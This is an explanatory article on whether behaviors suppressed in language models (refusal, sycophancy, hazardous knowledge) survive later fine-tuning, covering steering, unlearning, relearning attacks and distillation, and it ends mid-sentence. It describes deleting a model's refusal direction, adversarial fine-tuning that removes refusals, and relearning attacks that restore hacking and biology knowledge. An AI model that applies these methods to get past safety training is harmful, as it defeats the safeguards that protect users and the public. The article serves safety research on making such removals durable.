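# Does a behavior removed from a language model stay removed after further fine-tuning?

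## What it means to take a behavior out of a language model

A language model is a program that continues text. Companies that build these models often want a model to stop doing something it has learned, such as flattering users or explaining how to make a weapon. Several techniques can suppress such a behavior without training a new model from scratch. It is harder to know how long the suppression lasts, because a model usually keeps changing after its developer has finished with it.

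Suppose a company finds that its chat model flatters people. It suppresses the flattery, confirms on a few hundred test questions that the replies have become more candid, and releases the model. An insurance firm then trains the model a little further on its own support conversations, so that it picks up the firm's products and tone. This kind of further training, on a smaller and more specific body of data, is called fine-tuning. The firm isn't trying to bring the flattery back and probably doesn't know it was removed. Afterwards the flattery may still be gone, or it may have returned in part or in full. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) studied this question for one family of techniques in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*. Other researchers have studied it in models that "unlearned" dangerous facts and in models with safety training.

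### Weights, activations and directions

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes a sequence of tokens, computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are numbers set during training that stay fixed while the model runs. Inkling, a model that the AI company Thinking Machines released in July 2026, has 975 billion weights, according to the company's *Inkling Model Card* (2026).

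Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers (66 in Inkling). At each layer, the model computes a long list of numbers, or vector, for each token. This vector is the token's activation at that layer and, unlike the weights, it changes with every input. Anyone who has the weights can read and overwrite the activations while the model runs.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how layers pass information to later layers by adding to a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix of weights, computes a result, and adds that result back in. The stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the earlier layers have written, and what one layer writes stays there unless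 a later layer deletes it. The stream has hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, so different layers can write to different parts of it without interfering.

This additive structure is one reason researchers look for behaviors as directions. A direction is a vector *d* of length one in activation space, and the product *dᵀh* measures how much of it an activation *h* contains. According to the linear representation hypothesis, many concepts and behaviors correspond to directions, so the more of the refusal direction an activation contains, the more likely the model is to refuse. To find a behavior's direction, Glass and colleagues run the model on prompts that elicit the behavior and on prompts that do not, and record the activations at the last token of the user's turn. They average the activations in each group, subtract one average from the other, and scale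 the difference to length one.

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) applies much the same method to character traits, among them sycophancy (flattery). Anthropic has also linked the whole manner of a helpful assistant to a single direction, the "Assistant Axis". The hypothesis has exceptions, since some models represent the days of the week as a circle, which no single direction captures.

### Three places to intervene

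A developer can act on the activations while the model runs, rewrite the weights with a formula, or change the weights by training.

Run-time steering leaves the weights alone. At each token, added code either shifts the activation by a fixed amount along *d* or subtracts whatever the activation already contains along it:

*h′ = h − d(dᵀh)*

The company with the flattering chatbot could subtract the sycophancy direction in this way whenever the model writes a reply. The effect lasts only while the extra code runs, so a customer who downloads just the weights gets a model that still flatters users.

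A closed-form edit puts the change into the weights in one calculation, with no training. Each layer writes to the residual stream through an output matrix *W*, so that its contribution is *Wz* for some internal vector *z*. Subtracting the part along *d* from that contribution gives *(W − ddᵀW)z*, and a developer can therefore compute the new matrix once and store it:

*W′ = W − ddᵀW*

If the developer does this to every matrix that writes to the stream, no layer can write along *d*, and the model runs as fast as before with no extra code. Steering stored in the weights this way is called embedded steering. A standard example is deleting the refusal direction, which makes the model answer requests it used to decline. Multiplying the subtracted term by a factor between 0 and 1 weakens a behavior without deleting it. Adding the term instead of subtracting it strengthens the behavior, which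 is how Glass and colleagues make models answer more briefly. The fixed shift used in some run-time steering cannot be stored in these matrices because it does not depend on the activations.

Knowledge editing also makes a targeted change to the weights, but it alters only one stored fact. After a successful edit, a model that used to name Paris as the capital of France names a different city that the editor chose.

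Training is the bluntest instrument and the most common. Unlearning is training meant to make a model lose specified knowledge while it keeps the rest; a developer might want it to lose what it knows about enhancing viruses and still pass a biology exam. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, set out the basic recipe, gradient ascent. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to make the training text more probable. Gradient ascent runs the same procedure backwards on a forget set, the data whose influence is to go. Since this can badly damage everything else the model does, developers usually add a second term that protects performance on a retain set:

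*L = L_forget + λ L_retain*

Here *λ* sets the weight of the protection. Other methods scramble the model's activations on the forbidden topic, or train the model to reply "I don't know".

Some researchers object to calling all of this unlearning. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, would reserve the word for procedures that produce a model approximately indistinguishable from one retrained without the forget set. They would call the rest suppression, obfuscation, editing or refusal. Their objection is reasonable, because a behavior can stop appearing while whatever produces it remains in the model. Most of the literature still uses the word more loosely.

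Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) names the two usual methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the chat model is trained to give answers that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the second model and trains the chat model directly on the pairs. A model trained in either way refuses to give instructions for building a bomb, though its knowledge of chemistry may be unchanged.

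### What happens to the model afterwards

Fine-tuning comes in two main forms. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the customer provides prompts and the desired answers, and training makes those answers more probable, token by token. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more probable. The scores may come from a model of human preferences, as in RLHF, or from an automatic check, such as whether code runs correctly. The two forms can affect a suppressed behavior quite differently, because supervised data can include examples of the behavior, while reinforcement learning can reward it only if the model still sometimes produces it.

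Fine-tuning methods also differ in how many parameters they train. Full-parameter fine-tuning updates every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains an addition to some of the weight matrices, where each addition is the product of two thin matrices. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, full training adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 16 adjusts about 131,000, less than one percent. LoRA is more common because it needs fewer computing resources. Glass and colleagues nonetheless test full-parameter training, reasoning that an edit is least likely to survive when every weight can change.

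Fine-tuning can also be classified by the purpose of its data. It is benign when it uses ordinary data that was not chosen to undo the intervention, and adversarial when the data was chosen to bring the behavior back, typically harmful requests paired with obliging answers. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes the two by intent, calling them accidental and malicious tampering.

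Studies differ, though, in what they count as ordinary data. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) uses "benign" only for data with no harmful content and no examples of refusal. Glass and colleagues describe their supervised data as non-adversarial, but about one example in a thousand contains a refusal, and they count this weak opposing signal as part of the test. Both definitions are defensible, but they describe different experiments, so a result under one may not hold under the other.

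A model can also change without further training. Quantization, for example, stores each weight at lower numerical precision to save memory. Thinking Machines distributes Inkling in a 16-bit version that needs at least two terabytes of graphics-card memory and a 4-bit version that needs at least 600 gigabytes, so many users have a strong reason to choose the smaller one. Quantization adds no information to the model, but it rounds every weight, including the ones a developer has just adjusted, and rounding could erase a small enough adjustment.

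An adversarial prompt changes only the input, not the model's weights. The user rephrases a forbidden question, translates it, or puts it in a story. According to its model card, Inkling occasionally complies with harmful requests that are framed as role-play or phrased indirectly.

A suppression may survive one of these changes and fail under another, so calling a method durable means little without naming the change. Durability is the share of an intervention's effect on behavior that remains after that change.

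### Dispositions and knowledge

Refusing, flattering and running on at length are dispositions, or ways a model tends to respond across many subjects. Facts it can report, such as how to culture a pathogen, are knowledge. To keep a model from helping with a biological weapon, a company can train it to refuse or try to ensure that it lacks the relevant facts. Hossain and colleagues call these refusal-based and ignorance-based safeguards. The difference affects durability because a refusing model may still hold the facts, and anyone who removes the refusal can then get them. If the model lacks the facts, an attacker has to find them and teach them to it.

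Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* hypothesizes that much dangerous biology consists of specific empirical results (protocols, reagents, conditions) that a model learns from particular documents rather than by general reasoning. If so, a developer could leave those documents out of the original training and have less to remove later. The company treats this as an open question, since a model that reasons well enough might work out the missing results.

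The boundary between the two targets, knowledge and dispositions, is also hard to draw in practice. Yoon and colleagues consider a request to forget that Paris is the capital of France. It is unclear whether the model should also stop saying that the Eiffel Tower stands in the capital of France. Similarly, a request to forget Stephen King could cover his biography, his plots, quotations from his novels, or the films that others made of them. Someone has to decide what the request covers, and that is a policy decision that the training data cannot settle. If the developer then trains the model to say "I don't know" whenever King comes up, the model has acquired a disposition even though the target was knowledge.

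In some experiments, the removed behavior is itself a safeguard. Studies that delete the refusal direction start with a model that declines harmful requests and make it comply. When fine-tuning brings refusal back, the removal has failed, but the model has become safer. In a safety-trained model, by contrast, the old behavior is compliance with harmful requests, so its return does harm.

Researchers choose refusal partly because they understand it comparatively well and can count it reliably. But it may be a special case. A chat model has already learned to refuse, and Glass and colleagues suggest that it might recover refusal through existing pathways, without building new ones. Researchers therefore have to test in each experiment whether an unwelcome behavior would come back as readily.

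### Who is affected

Publishers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, have the least control over what happens to a model after release, because they cannot see what downloaders do with it or recall it. They expect fine-tuning and often advertise it. Thinking Machines, for example, presented Inkling as a base for customization, and said at its release that it was still studying how fine-tuning affects the model's safety behavior.

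Thinking Machines does not count refusal as a durable safeguard for open weights. Before releasing Inkling, it used adversarial fine-tuning to make copies comply with harmful requests, so it could learn what the model could do for someone who had removed its refusals. However, Hossain and colleagues observe that developers and researchers often assess safety only on the original model.

A company that keeps its weights private and sells fine-tuning as a service has more control than one that releases its weights. It can screen the customer's data, test the model after training, repair it if necessary and withdraw access. Screening can miss attacks, because an attacker can write training examples that pass the filter and still teach harmful behavior.

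OpenAI is phasing out self-serve fine-tuning. On May 7, 2026, it closed the service to organizations that had never used it, and existing customers will be unable to start new jobs from January 6, 2027. Amazon Web Services, by contrast, announced in *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (2026) that its customers can apply supervised, preference-based and reinforcement fine-tuning to 12 more open-weight models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

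## Suppression and removal, and how to tell them apart

A behavior is suppressed when the model no longer shows it but still contains whatever produced it. It is removed, in the strict sense, when whatever produced it is gone, so that getting the behavior back takes about as much training as teaching it to a model that never had it.

For facts there is a sharper definition, from Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*. Their example is the founding of the World Health Organization in 1948. Imagine that the year had been 1949, and that a developer trained a model on that world's texts and then ran the same unlearning procedure on it. If the procedure really removes the fact, nobody could tell from the final weights which world the model came from. Write *Y* for the true answer, *θ* for the trained weights and *U(θ)* for the weights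 after unlearning. Removal then requires

*I(U(θ); Y) = 0*

where *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The definition suits only facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge. Researchers can't compute this quantity for a large model, so they rely on experiments that give indirect evidence about it.

### Why the answers are not enough

The obvious way to tell suppression from removal is to ask the model about the material and count the right answers. *Compared to What?* (Kaleem, 2026) tests how well this works on models whose inner state was known in advance. Kaleem invented 156 people, gave each a birth city from a list of twelve, and taught 108 of the pairs to two small models, GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-0.6B-Base. Kaleem then froze the lower layers and trained the rest of each network to forget 48 of the 108 people, so whatever the lower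 layers held about those people's birth cities was still there. For comparison, Kaleem trained other copies on data that left out those 48 people.

Both kinds of model did equally badly when asked for the cities. Kaleem measured an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.58 on direct and reworded questions. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen fact scores higher in one model than in the other, so 0.5 means the scores don't separate the models. A linear probe, a small classifier trained to predict the city from the activations, separated the same models in the last layer with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.89.

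Output probabilities give more information than answers about whether a fact was suppressed or removed. A model never trained on facts about a person would rank that person's true city below the other eleven only by chance. In GPT-2, the never-taught model gave the true city an average log-probability of −9, while the two suppressed models gave it −28 and −46. Every unlearned model in the study showed such a gap. This check takes little compute, but it needs a never-taught model for comparison, and a developer could train a model to pass it.

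Ordinary fine-tuning also tends to suppress a behavior long before removing it. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained transformers on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only some of its rules. The models soon stopped using the dropped rules in their output, but they could still interpret those rules in a text and lost that ability only after orders of magnitude more training. The time to suppression was inversely proportional to the learning rate (the size of each training step), and the time to removal was inversely proportional to its square. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth therefore makes suppression take about ten times as many steps and removal about a hundred times as many.

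### The argument from fast relearning

Since answers can't settle the matter, researchers often train the model again and time the behavior's return. Much of the case against current unlearning methods rests on this argument:

1. The behavior returns after very little training.
2. A model that never had it would need much more.
3. So the unlearned model still stored what produces it.

A suppressed behavior can return quickly. In an experiment from *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), a model edited to withhold a memorized secret gave it again, with a probability above 0.9, after one to three steps of training on the secret itself. But a higher score alone does not show that a behavior has returned. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) describes small networks that report which attributes an input contains and were trained further to stop reporting one of them. In some of these networks, taking the absolute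 value of the suppressed score made it large again, but also made it large for inputs without the attribute. Restoring a saved bias term made the networks detect the attribute again. Similarly, if a language model names cities more freely after fine-tuning, that counts as recovery only if it names the right ones.

The claim about the never-taught model is the weak point. Deeb and Roger note that relearning times usually come without a reliable baseline, and a network with random weights is a poor one. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained chess models on complete games but withheld the training signal at every position where the player was in check. When they restored the signal, the models reached the target level with less than one percent of the training tokens that a same-size model needed from random weights,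 or 3 to 8 percent counting a warm-up phase that contained none of the restored signal. No one had ever trained these models to answer a check, so they had no earlier skill to recover. They learned faster mostly because of their general knowledge of chess. A scrambled version of the rule, just as hard to learn from scratch, took 2.4 to 16 times as much data as the real one.

So a behavior that returns after one percent of the training it first took was not necessarily still stored in the model. To find out, the model has to be compared with one of the same size and general training that lacks only the material in question. Even then, a model that has unlearned the material may not relearn it faster than one that never had it. *UNO* (2025) makes this comparison for image generators trained to forget one class of picture. After the same retraining, the unlearned generators produced less of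 the forgotten class than a generator that had never been taught it when the pictures were handwritten digits, but more when they were faces.

### Does the test teach the answers again?

The main objection to relearning tests is that fine-tuning a model on forgotten facts shows it those facts again, so its later success may be new learning.

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, found that fine-tuning can raise a model's accuracy on questions about facts it never knew, even when the test questions differ from the training questions. They used Phi-1.5, which was released before the TOFU benchmark was written. TOFU consists of questions about invented authors, so the model couldn't already have known about them. After fine-tuning on 100 to 500 multiple-choice questions made from TOFU, its accuracy on other TOFU questions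 rose substantially. The questions evidently share patterns that help a model guess.

An optimized attack prompt could also, in principle, supply all the answers it seems to recover from an unlearned model. Feng and colleagues estimate that such a prompt can carry about 1,500 bits of information in 100 tokens. The answers that these prompts had drawn from an unlearned model on a biology test amount to about 1,430 bits.

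Deeb and Roger answer the objection by splitting the facts into two sets, *T* and *V*, chosen so that knowing one set doesn't help a model infer the other. They make the model unlearn both, retrain it on *T* only, and test it on *V*. Suppose *T* contains the fact that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975, and *V* the fact that Pac-Man came out in 1980. After unlearning, the model gets both dates wrong. The tester then retrains it on the first date and asks for the second. The first date doesn't imply the second, so if the model now answers 1980, it must have known or guessed. It could guess the answer to one question with four options, but luck couldn't explain a high score over many such questions. The test works if unlearning has mostly taught the model to withhold a certain kind of fact, because training it to answer some of them then leads it to answer the rest.

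In the actual experiments, Deeb and Roger mainly used Llama 3 with eight billion weights. They divided each body of facts into five groups of 157 questions, unlearned all five, retrained on four and tested on the fifth. The facts were dates of events, general exam questions, and questions about hazardous biology and hacking. They tried gradient ascent with a retain term, training on wrong answers, and an activation-scrambling method called representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). They tuned each method so that accuracy on material the model should keep fell by no more than 5 percent. Their result is a ratio:

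*recovery = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy on V of the original model after retraining*

For facts learned in pretraining, recovery was at least 88 percent with every method. The ratio slightly overstates recovery because it doesn't subtract correct guesses. If the original model scored 70 percent on four-option questions, a model that knew nothing would still score 25 percent by guessing, which would count as 36 percent recovery. But 88 percent is still far above what guessing could produce.

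Training on *T* could have taught the model something about *V*. Deeb and Roger checked this with made-up birth years. A model that had never seen those years reached at most 31.2 percent on *V* after training on *T*, not much above chance. They couldn't run the same check on the pretraining facts, because no copy of Llama 3 lacks them. For those facts, the independence of *T* and *V* depends on how carefully they sorted the questions.

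The result was different when Deeb and Roger first taught the model the birth years by fine-tuning and then applied unlearning. Recovery stayed below 35 percent for two of the three methods but remained high for RMU. Knowledge from a brief fine-tuning phase may be easier to remove than knowledge from pretraining. Benchmarks that teach a model invented facts and then test unlearning on them could therefore make a method look better than it is.

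A high score on *V* is good evidence that the facts were still there, but a low score doesn't prove that they are gone. An unlearning method might hide each fact in a different part of the network, so that uncovering some would not uncover the others. The test also doesn't suit a skill such as programming, which nobody can divide into independent halves.

The test separates better methods from worse ones. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports results for Llama-3.1-8B on questions about hacking. The original model scored 57.6 percent. RMU cut that to 28.7 percent, and retraining on *T* brought it back to 54.6 percent. With a newer combination of techniques, the score was 25.9 percent after unlearning and 31.6 percent after retraining.

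Kaleem ran a similar test on the invented people, retraining models on half of the forgotten ones and testing them on the other half. The baseline was a model that had never been taught about these people. On a scale where the baseline scores 0 and a model that never unlearned anything scores 1, Qwen3 models unlearned by negative preference optimization (NPO), which treats the forbidden answers as dispreferred, scored 0.70 to 0.84. But linear probes could predict the cities from these models' activations hardly better than from the never-taught model's. So "stored" in the relearning argument can't just mean "readable from the activations". Kaleem suggests that the weights may still be close to their old values, which would make relearning fast even when the cities can't be read from the activations. However, these models are small, and the relearning comparison used only one never-taught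 copy.

### Copying a model that never learned

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) made the comparison even stricter by giving the unlearned and never-taught models almost identical outputs, to isolate the effect of the difference in their weights. They trained a reference model of 100 million weights on two billion tokens, half English and half Korean, then tried to remove its knowledge of Korean. They also trained an "oracle" of the same design on one billion tokens of only English.

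They then trained two students to imitate the oracle on text in both languages. One student started from the reference model's weights, and so from a network that knew Korean. The other started from random weights. Training a model on another model's output probabilities in this way is known as distillation. It minimized the Kullback–Leibler divergence

*D = Σ p_oracle(t) log [p_oracle(t) / p_student(t)]*

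where the sum runs over every possible next token *t*. This quantity is zero only if both models give every token the same probability, and for both students it fell close to zero. Judged by its outputs, the student that had known Korean was now an ideal product of unlearning. It would presumably pass Kaleem's probability check too.

Lee and colleagues next trained both students and the oracle on Korean text for 500 steps, or about eight million tokens. They repeated this at ten learning rates and recorded the best result an attacker could have obtained at each point. The student that started from the reference model learned Korean quickly, while the one that started from random weights was about as slow as the oracle. They found the same pattern in larger models that had to forget multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction.

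All three models received the same retraining, so the quick relearner's advantage must come from the weights it inherited. This experiment is the best support for the relearning argument because it provides the baseline that the second premise needs. It also shows that training a model's outputs, even to near perfection, can leave the old capability easy to relearn.

If the inherited weights are the problem, a developer can train a new network without them. Lee and colleagues applied an ordinary unlearning method, then distilled the unlearned model into a randomly initialized network. The new network relearned much more slowly than the unlearned model, and in some cases almost as slowly as the oracle. Its resistance to relearning still depends on how well the first model was unlearned. In the arithmetic experiment, RMU harmed addition and subtraction more than a rival method did and left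 more multiplication and division intact, and the network distilled from the RMU model was less resistant to relearning.

Training a new network from scratch is expensive. Companies that already distill large models into smaller, cheaper ones could add an unlearning step beforehand at little extra cost. For everyone else, Lee and colleagues propose damaging the old weights only in part:

*θ_new = (1 − α)θ + αβN*

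Here *θ* is the unlearned model, *N* is random noise, *α* sets how much of the old network to overwrite and *β* sets the strength of the noise. With *α* at 0 the network is unchanged, and with both settings at 1 random noise replaces it entirely. The developer then repairs the damaged network by distilling the unlearned model into it. More damage made the removed behavior harder to retrain, but the repair took longer. At the strongest setting, the repaired model was as robust as one trained on perfectly filtered data and took 60 to 80 percent of the compute.

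Those results come from the small language and arithmetic models. On Gemma-2-2B, a model with about two billion weights, the method slowed the relearning of hazardous biology and hacking. But it also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, by nearly five points, and its overall trade-off was no better than that of other methods. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the short repair phase, which used only 0.015 percent as much text as the original training. They may be right, but their experiments don't show it at this scale. Heavier damage left the model at 25 percent on MMLU, the level of random guessing.

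### Reading the knowledge in the weights

In a language model, the claim that knowledge is still in the weights is always an inference. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, used networks small enough to inspect. They trained two-layer networks to decide whether an input satisfies a logical formula of this kind:

*(x₁ and x₂ and x₃ and x₄) or (x₅ and x₆ and x₇ and x₈)*

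Each bracket, or clause, stands for one concept. Some first-layer neurons have clearly positive weights on the variables of a particular clause, so researchers can see from the weights whether the network still encodes that clause.

Kodama and colleagues erased clauses by gradient ascent, "task vector" subtraction, and distillation. To subtract a task vector, they trained a copy of the network further on the clause, measured how its weights moved, and moved the original's weights the opposite way. To distill the network, they trained a new, randomly initialized one to imitate it, using only examples of the other clauses. They tuned each method so that the network no longer detected the target clause but still detected the others. After gradient ascent or task-vector subtraction, the weights that encoded the erased clause had barely changed direction, whereas the corresponding weights in the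 distilled network bore no relation to the originals.

The networks then went through up to 60 rounds of further training. For formulas whose clauses share no variables, the table gives the median number of rounds before a network again detected 80 percent of the target cases.

| Erasure method | Trained on the erased clause | Trained on all clauses | Trained on other clauses only |
|---|---|---|---|
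| Gradient ascent | 7 | 9 | 37 (54% of runs never got there) |
| Task vector | 10 | 10 | 14 (17% never got there) |
| Distillation | 17 | never | never |

The last column addresses the re-teaching objection, because that training data contained no examples of the erased clause and many networks recovered it anyway. To test whether the weights had drifted back into range by chance, Kodama and colleagues measured how much of the weights' movement was parallel to the line between the erased and the original network. For task vectors, the average share was between 0.91 and 1, while random drift over the four to eight weights in a clause would give roughly 0.3 to 0.4. The researchers' explanation is that concepts share parts of their encoding, so training on the remaining clauses moves the shared parts back to where they were.

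It isn't clear how far this applies to transformers. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, the edited model did not output the secret during fifty steps of training on unrelated background text, but it did after one to three steps of training on the secret itself.

### The controls a durability claim needs

Anyone who reports that a behavior did or didn't survive fine-tuning should run the same fine-tuning on the untouched model. If the once-flattering chatbot is still candid after the insurance firm's fine-tuning, the firm's support data may simply be dry enough to make any model candid. Running the fine-tuning on the untouched model isolates its effect. It also sets the level that counts as full recovery, which is why Deeb and Roger put that result in the denominator. A claim of strict removal also requires a comparison with a model that was never taught the behavior. Such a model seldom exists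 for a large released model, so most of these comparisons use small models or invented facts.

A claim that a removal is durable also needs a score for general ability, since a broken model doesn't show the unwanted behavior either. In tests by Xiao and colleagues, RMU made the model forget the hacking questions but also lowered its MMLU score from 65.1 to 52.8. Kaleem found that gradient ascent with a retain term made both small models forget the cities only after their predictions of ordinary text had worsened beyond a preset limit.

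Finally, the tester should state the training budget: how much data, of what kind and in what format, for how many steps and at which learning rates. Feng and colleagues also want testers to declare an "injection budget", a cap on how much new information the test may put into the model. The tester should report the format of the test as well, because multiple-choice scores can overstate recovery. The tester should also try more than one attack. When Lee and colleagues tried seven kinds on Gemma-2-2B, a defense that adds noise to the model's internal representations held up better against some of them, but was much weaker when the attacker slightly perturbed the weights before retraining.

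## Steering written into the weights, then fine-tuned

Embedded steering is convenient for testing durability because the developer knows exactly which weights the edit changed. After further training, a researcher can check separately whether the behavior has returned and whether the weights have moved back to their values before the edit. Glass and colleagues checked both and found that refusal often returned while the edit stayed almost intact.

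### Why a matrix can hold a projection but not a shift

For any direction *d* of length one, storing *W − ddᵀW* in place of *W* has exactly the same effect as run-time projection, because the grouping of matrix products doesn't affect the result:

*Wz − d(dᵀWz) = (W − ddᵀW)z*

The bracket on the right contains no *z*, so it is the same for every input. Multiplying the new matrix by *dᵀ* confirms that it no longer writes along *d*. Because *d* has length one, *dᵀd* = 1, and

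*dᵀ(W − ddᵀW) = dᵀW − dᵀW = 0*

For example, if *d* = (0.6, 0.8) and *Wz* = (5, 10), the amount of *Wz* along *d* is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 10 = 11. Subtracting 11*d* = (6.6, 8.8) from *Wz* leaves (−1.6, 1.2), whose dot product with *d* is zero.

The developer has to edit every matrix that writes to the residual stream. These are the token embedding, which supplies each token's starting vector, and the output matrices of attention and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) in every layer. Attention moves information between tokens, and the MLP processes each token separately.

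If the developer subtracts the term with a scaling factor *a*, the edited matrix writes 1 − *a* times the original amount along *d*. If the developer adds the term instead, the matrix writes 1 + *a* times that amount. Amplification can therefore strengthen a feature already in the activations but cannot create one that is absent.

Steering by a constant shift adds the same vector *c* whatever the input. To store it in the same place, the developer would need a matrix *M* with *Mz = Wz + c* for every *z*, or

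*(M − W)z = c*

Doubling *z* doubles the left side and leaves the right side alone. The equation can hold for every *z* only if *c* is zero.

Some networks can also store the shift in a bias, a fixed term that a layer adds after multiplying by its matrix. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) shows how to do this for a method that makes a model more truthful by adding a constant vector at each layer. If a model has no such bias, the developer would have to add one to the architecture.

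A matrix can also imitate a shift approximately, because activations do not average to zero. Write *μ* for the average of *z*. A change *ΔW* in the weights then adds

*ΔWz = ΔWμ + ΔW(z − μ)*

The first term is the same for every input. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) trained LoRA updates on 18 language models in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, and found that this constant term accounted for 89 percent of the squared length of what the updates added. A small weight change can therefore shift every activation in the same direction, which helps explain how a steered behavior returns.

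### Five models after further training

Glass and colleagues used five instruction-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion weights: three Llama models, Qwen3-14B and SOLAR-10.7B. They suppressed refusal in one set of copies and amplified brevity in another. They projected the refusal direction out of the Llama models completely, but only weakened it in Qwen3 and SOLAR, by amounts that varied by layer. The strength of the brevity edit also varied by layer in all five models, because doubling the direction everywhere had produced degenerate text.

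They then fine-tuned all the weights of each steered copy. The supervised runs used 262,144 examples from OpenOrca, a public collection of instructions and model-written answers, in 1,024 steps of 256 examples. An estimated 0.1 percent of these examples are refusals, which is about 260 in total, or one every four steps.

The reinforcement-learning (RLHF) runs took about 420 steps on prompts from Anthropic's hh-rlhf dataset, with a reward model that gave harmful answers low scores. This training also pushes a steered model back toward refusing, but more weakly, because the model rarely produces a refusal that can be rewarded.

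To measure refusal, the researchers gave each model 100 harmful requests and had another language model label the replies. To measure brevity, they counted the tokens in each model's replies to 300 prompts that invite long answers, each followed by an instruction to answer very briefly.

They summarize the results as preservation:

*P = (R_original − R_fine-tuned) / (R_original − R_steered)*

Here *R* is the refusal rate, or the average reply length when the behavior is brevity. Llama-3-8B refused 98 percent of the harmful requests at first, 4 percent after steering and 45 percent after supervised fine-tuning. Its preservation score is (0.98 − 0.45) / (0.98 − 0.04) = 0.53 / 0.94 = 0.56, so a little over half of the effect survived. A score of 1 means all of the effect survived, and 0 means the behavior returned to its original level. The score exceeds 1 if fine-tuning adds to the effect,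 and falls below 0 if fine-tuning moves the behavior past its original level.

The refusal rates, in percent, were:

| Model | Original | Steered | After supervised | After RLHF | *P*, supervised | *P*, RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97 | 8 | 63 | 8 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96 | 1 | 51 | 1 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3-8B | 98 | 4 | 45 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.01 |
| Qwen3-14B | 99 | 12 | 86 | 14 | 0.15 | 0.98 |
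| SOLAR-10.7B | 60 | 4 | 62 | 10 | −0.04 | 0.89 |
| Average | 90 | 6 | 61 | 7 | 0.31 | 0.98 |

The average reply lengths, rounded to whole tokens, were:

| Model | Original | Steered | After supervised | After RLHF | *P*, supervised | *P*, RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82 | 53 | 53 | 55 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 170 | 85 | 70 | 77 | 1.18 | 1.09 |
| Llama-3-8B | 130 | 76 | 64 | 75 | 1.22 | 1.02 |
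| Qwen3-14B | 31 | 17 | 27 | 15 | 0.29 | 1.13 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 127 | 72 | 128 | 75 | −0.03 | 0.96 |
| Average | 108 | 61 | 69 | 59 | 0.73 | 1.03 |

Both edits kept almost all of their effect through RLHF, but refusal suppression lost 69 percent of its effect in supervised training. These results don't show which training method weakens such edits more, because the supervised runs used different data, more than twice as many steps and a learning rate ten times as high, and only those runs gave the model written refusals to imitate.

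Glass and colleagues also ran supervised training on the unsteered models. The average refusal rate of these models rose from 90 to 94 percent, so training on OpenOrca barely changes how often an ordinary model refuses. The large rise in the steered copies therefore happened because they lost the steering effect.

Using these controls as the baseline changes some of the preservation scores. Untouched SOLAR refused 60 percent of the requests before supervised training and 79 percent after it. The steered copy ended at 62 percent, which is a total loss under the formula. But that is 17 points below the fine-tuned control, or 0.30 of the original 56-point effect. Comparing all five models with their fine-tuned controls raises average preservation for refusal from 0.31 to 0.38.

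The same correction lowers the brevity score after RLHF from 1.03 to 0.86, because RLHF alone shortened the unsteered models' replies from 107.8 tokens to 95.9. There is no such control for brevity after supervised training, where two of the Llama models' replies became even shorter than steering had made them. The OpenOrca answers may be the reason.

The results also differed a great deal between models. After supervised training, the Llama models kept more of both edits than Qwen3 and SOLAR did. For refusal, the kind of edit could explain this, since only the Llama models had the direction removed completely. But all five models received the same kind of brevity edit, and Qwen3 and SOLAR still lost most of it, which suggests that something about the models matters. Qwen3's brevity score is hard to interpret because its replies were only 31 tokens long to begin with, so a rise of about ten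 tokens was enough to produce a low preservation score. The researchers repeated only one condition, RLHF on the refusal-suppressed Qwen3, where five runs gave refusal rates between 13 and 16 percent. They did not repeat the supervised runs, where most of the differences appeared.

They attribute the overall pattern to the training data. OpenOrca contains refusals but little that directly contradicts brevity, so training pushed harder against the refusal edit than against the brevity edit. This fits the averages but not SOLAR, whose replies returned to full length on the same data. Supervised data can also push a model toward longer replies even if no example includes a request for them, because every training answer has some length. A better test would vary the share of refusals in the data and include a version with none. Without that version, we don't know whether the 260 or so refusals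 brought refusal back or whether ordinary helpful answers would have been enough.

### How much of the edit came back

The product *dᵀW* is a row of numbers, one for each input to the matrix, giving how strongly that input writes along *d*. Glass and colleagues compare the length of this row, its "write pattern", at three stages and call the result the vector recovery ratio:

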